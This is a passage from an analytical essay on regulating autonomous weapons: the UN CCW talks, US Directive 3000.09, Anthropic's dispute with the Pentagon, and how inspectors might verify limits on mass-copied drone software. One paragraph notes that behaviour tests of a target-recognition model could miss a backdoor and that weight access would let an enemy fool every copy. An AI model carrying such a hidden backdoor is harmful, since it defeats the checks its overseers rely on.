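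Under the draft, states and individuals stay responsible for their decisions, and states must have ways to investigate and report possible violations. This would help with copied weapons only if investigators could find out which version a drone had been running, but the adopted text no longer mentions traceability. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text also drops predictability, reliability, explainability, ethical considerations and references to design and development. The organisation blames Russia and the United States, among others, for insisting on changes that weakened widely supported provisions.

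One clause in the December draft mentioned quantity. Under it, states were not to manufacture, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that can't be used lawfully, except in "the minimum quantity necessary" for training and developing countermeasures. The chair deleted the paragraph on 3 September because some delegations wouldn't accept "shall", which sounds like treaty language, and "should" might have weakened existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. The clause would have done little to restrain mass replication, since it covered only weapons that were already unlawful to use. Armenia complained, more relevantly, that the text didn't deal with the transfer of autonomous weapons or the risk of their reaching the wrong hands.

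Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations. It also stated for the record that nothing in them requires states to share source code or training data, both of which inspectors would have wanted to see.

### Two more years of talks

The Seventh Review Conference of the CCW opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the elements. Amnesty International, Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Austria had warned in September that another mandate only for discussion would settle nothing.

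The conference ended on 21 November with a weaker mandate, which, Anews reports, gives the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. The instrument could still be a binding protocol. The mandate says "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

Russia led the opposition. Its delegate had said in September that existing law was enough, that he saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. Infocom reports that some formal sessions were cancelled because of Russian objections to the rules of procedure. The United States also opposed binding rules. But according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian report, diplomats accuse Russia of deliberate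 obstruction and describe the Americans as looking for wording that everyone could accept.

The number of states in favour depends on what one counts. In September, 76 states supported negotiations, 70 of them parties to the convention. By November, LB.ua put the number wanting a new treaty at over 100, and counted Ukraine among the countries that supported a protocol or were open to one. In October, 163 states supported a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations, but voting for a resolution is a much smaller commitment than joining a treaty. The positions of Britain, France and Germany are unclear, because Antena 3 says that European states were willing to accept a protocol but also lists these three among the opponents of binding law.

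The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the outcome and wants two rules that the experts left out, which it explains in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). One would ban autonomous weapons that target people, because it is hard to imagine realistic fighting in which they would not risk attacking civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The other would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A tank remains a military object, but a bus that carried troops in the morning may be back in civilian use when the drone arrives. Both rules would suit copied weapons, because every copy could carry the same short list of permitted targets.

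Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate one outside the CCW, as states did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008. This would avoid the Russian veto, but the treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and those with the biggest drone programmes would probably stay out.

### What the Pentagon requires

For at least the next two years, national policy will matter more than the international talks in Geneva. The best-known policy is US Directive 3000.09. Its January 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a human to approve every attack, though it is often described that way. A careful decision to launch a weapon that then picks its own targets can meet the requirement.

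The directive requires realistic testing. The weapon must also finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator what to do. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The first approval comes from the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

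Several kinds of weapon skip this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected
- supervised systems that defend a base, ship or vehicle against sudden or overwhelming attack
- supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jammers

The deputy secretary can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need, though not the legal review.

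The directive doesn't limit quantity, so once officials have approved a design, the Pentagon can buy any number of units. The directive is stricter about reuse than the Geneva draft because its rule on variants covers changes in operating environment as well as software. But the Pentagon can rewrite the directive, and Congress has required only that the Pentagon notify it of changes.

The main shift in 2026 was in contract terms. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy in which he told officials to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. A supplier that signed such a contract could no longer forbid lawful uses.

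### Can a supplier set limits?

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude language models, refused to drop two exceptions from its terms, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Claude was already running on the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that today's leading AI models were not reliable enough to run them. He offered to help improve their reliability.

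Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans for either use and that the law already limited them. They objected to a private company deciding which lawful operations the military could carry out, especially if a commander might have to check with a supplier in an emergency.

On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. Anthropic sued, and in late March a federal judge in California blocked the measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law while the case against it continued.

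Each side had a reasonable point. Elected governments should decide how to fight, but a manufacturer that thinks its product will fail in a particular job can decline to sell it for that job. Punishing the manufacturer goes well beyond buying from someone else, which the Pentagon could easily do. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours. As published, its clause on autonomous weapons applied where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require human approval of each attack, so the clause is a much weaker limit than Anthropic's.

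A supplier's ability to enforce a limit also depends on where the model runs. A company that runs its model on its own servers may be able to notice forbidden uses and cut off access. A small target-recognition model on a drone runs without a connection to the developer, and an army that has the file can install it on another thousand drones without asking. The developer could sue for breach of contract only if it learned of the copying.

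### Which limits could inspectors check?

Suppose that two neighbouring states agreed to limit mass-replicated weapons between them. They would have several options:

| Limit | What inspectors could check | How a state could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on machines | Drones, vehicles and launchers in depots and factories | Build in small workshops, or keep civilian drones ready to convert |
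| Ban on targeting people | Warheads, and the model's answers to test images | Change the target settings after the visit |
| Register of software versions | The file's fingerprint on a sample of machines | Install a different file later |
| Export controls | Shipments of drones, engines and chips | Send the model over the internet |
| Approval before reuse | Signed records of tests and approvals | Approve everything, or backdate the records |

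A cap works best for large machines. A Shahed-type drone needs an engine, a warhead and a sizeable factory, which satellites can photograph. One person can assemble a first-person-view drone in a flat with a soldering iron, and many of its parts are also used in hobby drones. A cap on stocks also doesn't limit how many machines an army uses. An army that may hold 10,000 drones and replaces 5,000 losses a month will use 60,000 replacements in a year without breaking the cap. To prevent this, the treaty would have to limit production too, which a country under invasion would be very unlikely to accept.

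Software is harder to limit because copying a file uses up nothing an inspector could count. An army could declare a model on 500 drones and keep an undeclared copy on a memory card. Deleting the file also proves little, since nobody can show that no other copy exists.

Nor does a drone's appearance reveal what its software allows. An ordinary detection model may recognise both trucks and people, and a line in a settings file can tell the drone which of them to attack. Suppose a treaty permits autonomous attacks on vehicles only. A drone that complies at noon could break the treaty at five past, after a technician changes that line, with the same body and the same weights. Removing a requirement for the operator's approval could be just as quick. The time a state needs to convert its whole fleet is roughly:

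conversion time = number of drones × minutes per drone / number of technicians

A hundred technicians, each taking five minutes per drone, could update 10,000 drones in 500 minutes, or a little over eight hours. A fleet that passed inspection one day could therefore become a prohibited one by the next. The capability-based definition in the Geneva elements may help, because it covers any drone that can choose targets, even when that function is switched off. But if being one update away from autonomy counts as a capability, the definition could also cover a huge number of drones.

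### Factories, hardware and logs

Factory inspections have worked before. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk and checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. The same method could give a reasonably accurate count of large attack drones, but it would be useless for counting small ones that leave the factory in a van or a rucksack.

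Inspectors could also take a random sample of machines and compare each file's fingerprint with the register. If a fraction f of the fleet runs a forbidden version and inspectors check s machines, then for a large fleet:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − f)ˢ

If 1,000 of 10,000 drones are running a prohibited copy of an AI system, a random sample of 30 has about a 96 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only 50 are, the chance is about 14 percent. As long as the state shows inspectors its whole fleet, sampling is therefore good at catching large-scale cheating, which is what a limit on mass replication is meant to prevent.

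A matching fingerprint proves that the file is the declared one, but doesn't show how the model behaves. To check that, inspectors would have to run the model on test images, and these tests could miss a backdoor. States also have a good reason to keep inspectors away from the weights, because access to them would help an enemy fool every copy. One compromise would be to test the model on a sealed computer guarded by its owner, so that inspectors see its answers but can't take the file. Frequent updates would make this tedious, because a state that retrains its model every fortnight would need a new test each time to keep the register up to date.

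Hardware limits are harder to remove than software limits. A treaty could require each drone to have a physical switch that arms it only on an operator's signal. Technicians would need tools and time to remove the switch, and inspectors could look for it. A secure chip could also block unregistered software and sign a record of what the drone had run. But both states would have to trust the chip's maker, and jamming the operator's signal would make the switch useless.

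Logs are much better for investigating an incident than for proving that none occurred. One-way drones destroy their logs, and a state can withhold other logs on the grounds that they reveal its tactics, which is true.

Export controls also treat hardware and model files differently. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among exporters, is strictest about drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, far beyond what a quadcopter can do. In January 2025 the United States announced controls on the weights of the most powerful AI models, then abandoned them in May. Those controls would not have covered target-recognition models, which take far less computing to train. Controls on engines and chips can still raise a buyer's costs, although Russia's access to Nvidia processors through the grey market suggests that these controls are often evaded.

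Approval before reuse is the easiest of these limits to adopt but the hardest for a foreign state to check. An army could require a new test and a named officer's signature whenever a machine's theatre, task or model changes, and refuse to arm any machine whose record is incomplete. The army's own auditors could enforce these rules, but a rival would have to take the army's word that it was following them.

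### The treaty that counted tanks

The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe shows that numerical limits can work when the weapons are easy to count. It allowed NATO and the Warsaw Pact 20,000 tanks each between the Atlantic and the Urals, and also capped artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. The parties exchanged lists of their equipment by unit and location, and inspectors visited at short notice. They destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons. A surprise attack across Europe became much harder to prepare, because nobody can assemble thousands of tanks overnight without being seen.

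States still looked for loopholes. Before signing the treaty, the Soviet Union moved huge amounts of equipment east of the Urals, which was legal. It then claimed that several army divisions were exempt because it had reassigned them to coastal defence, and gave way only after months of argument. The treaty broke down when the hostility it was meant to manage returned. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in 2023.

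Its negotiators even had to deal with machines that looked alike. The treaty exempted from its caps some vehicles that had the same chassis as a troop carrier but no room for an infantry squad. An inspector who doubted that a vehicle qualified could look inside. But an inspector who opened a small drone would find a chip that looks the same whether or not its software waits for a person's approval.
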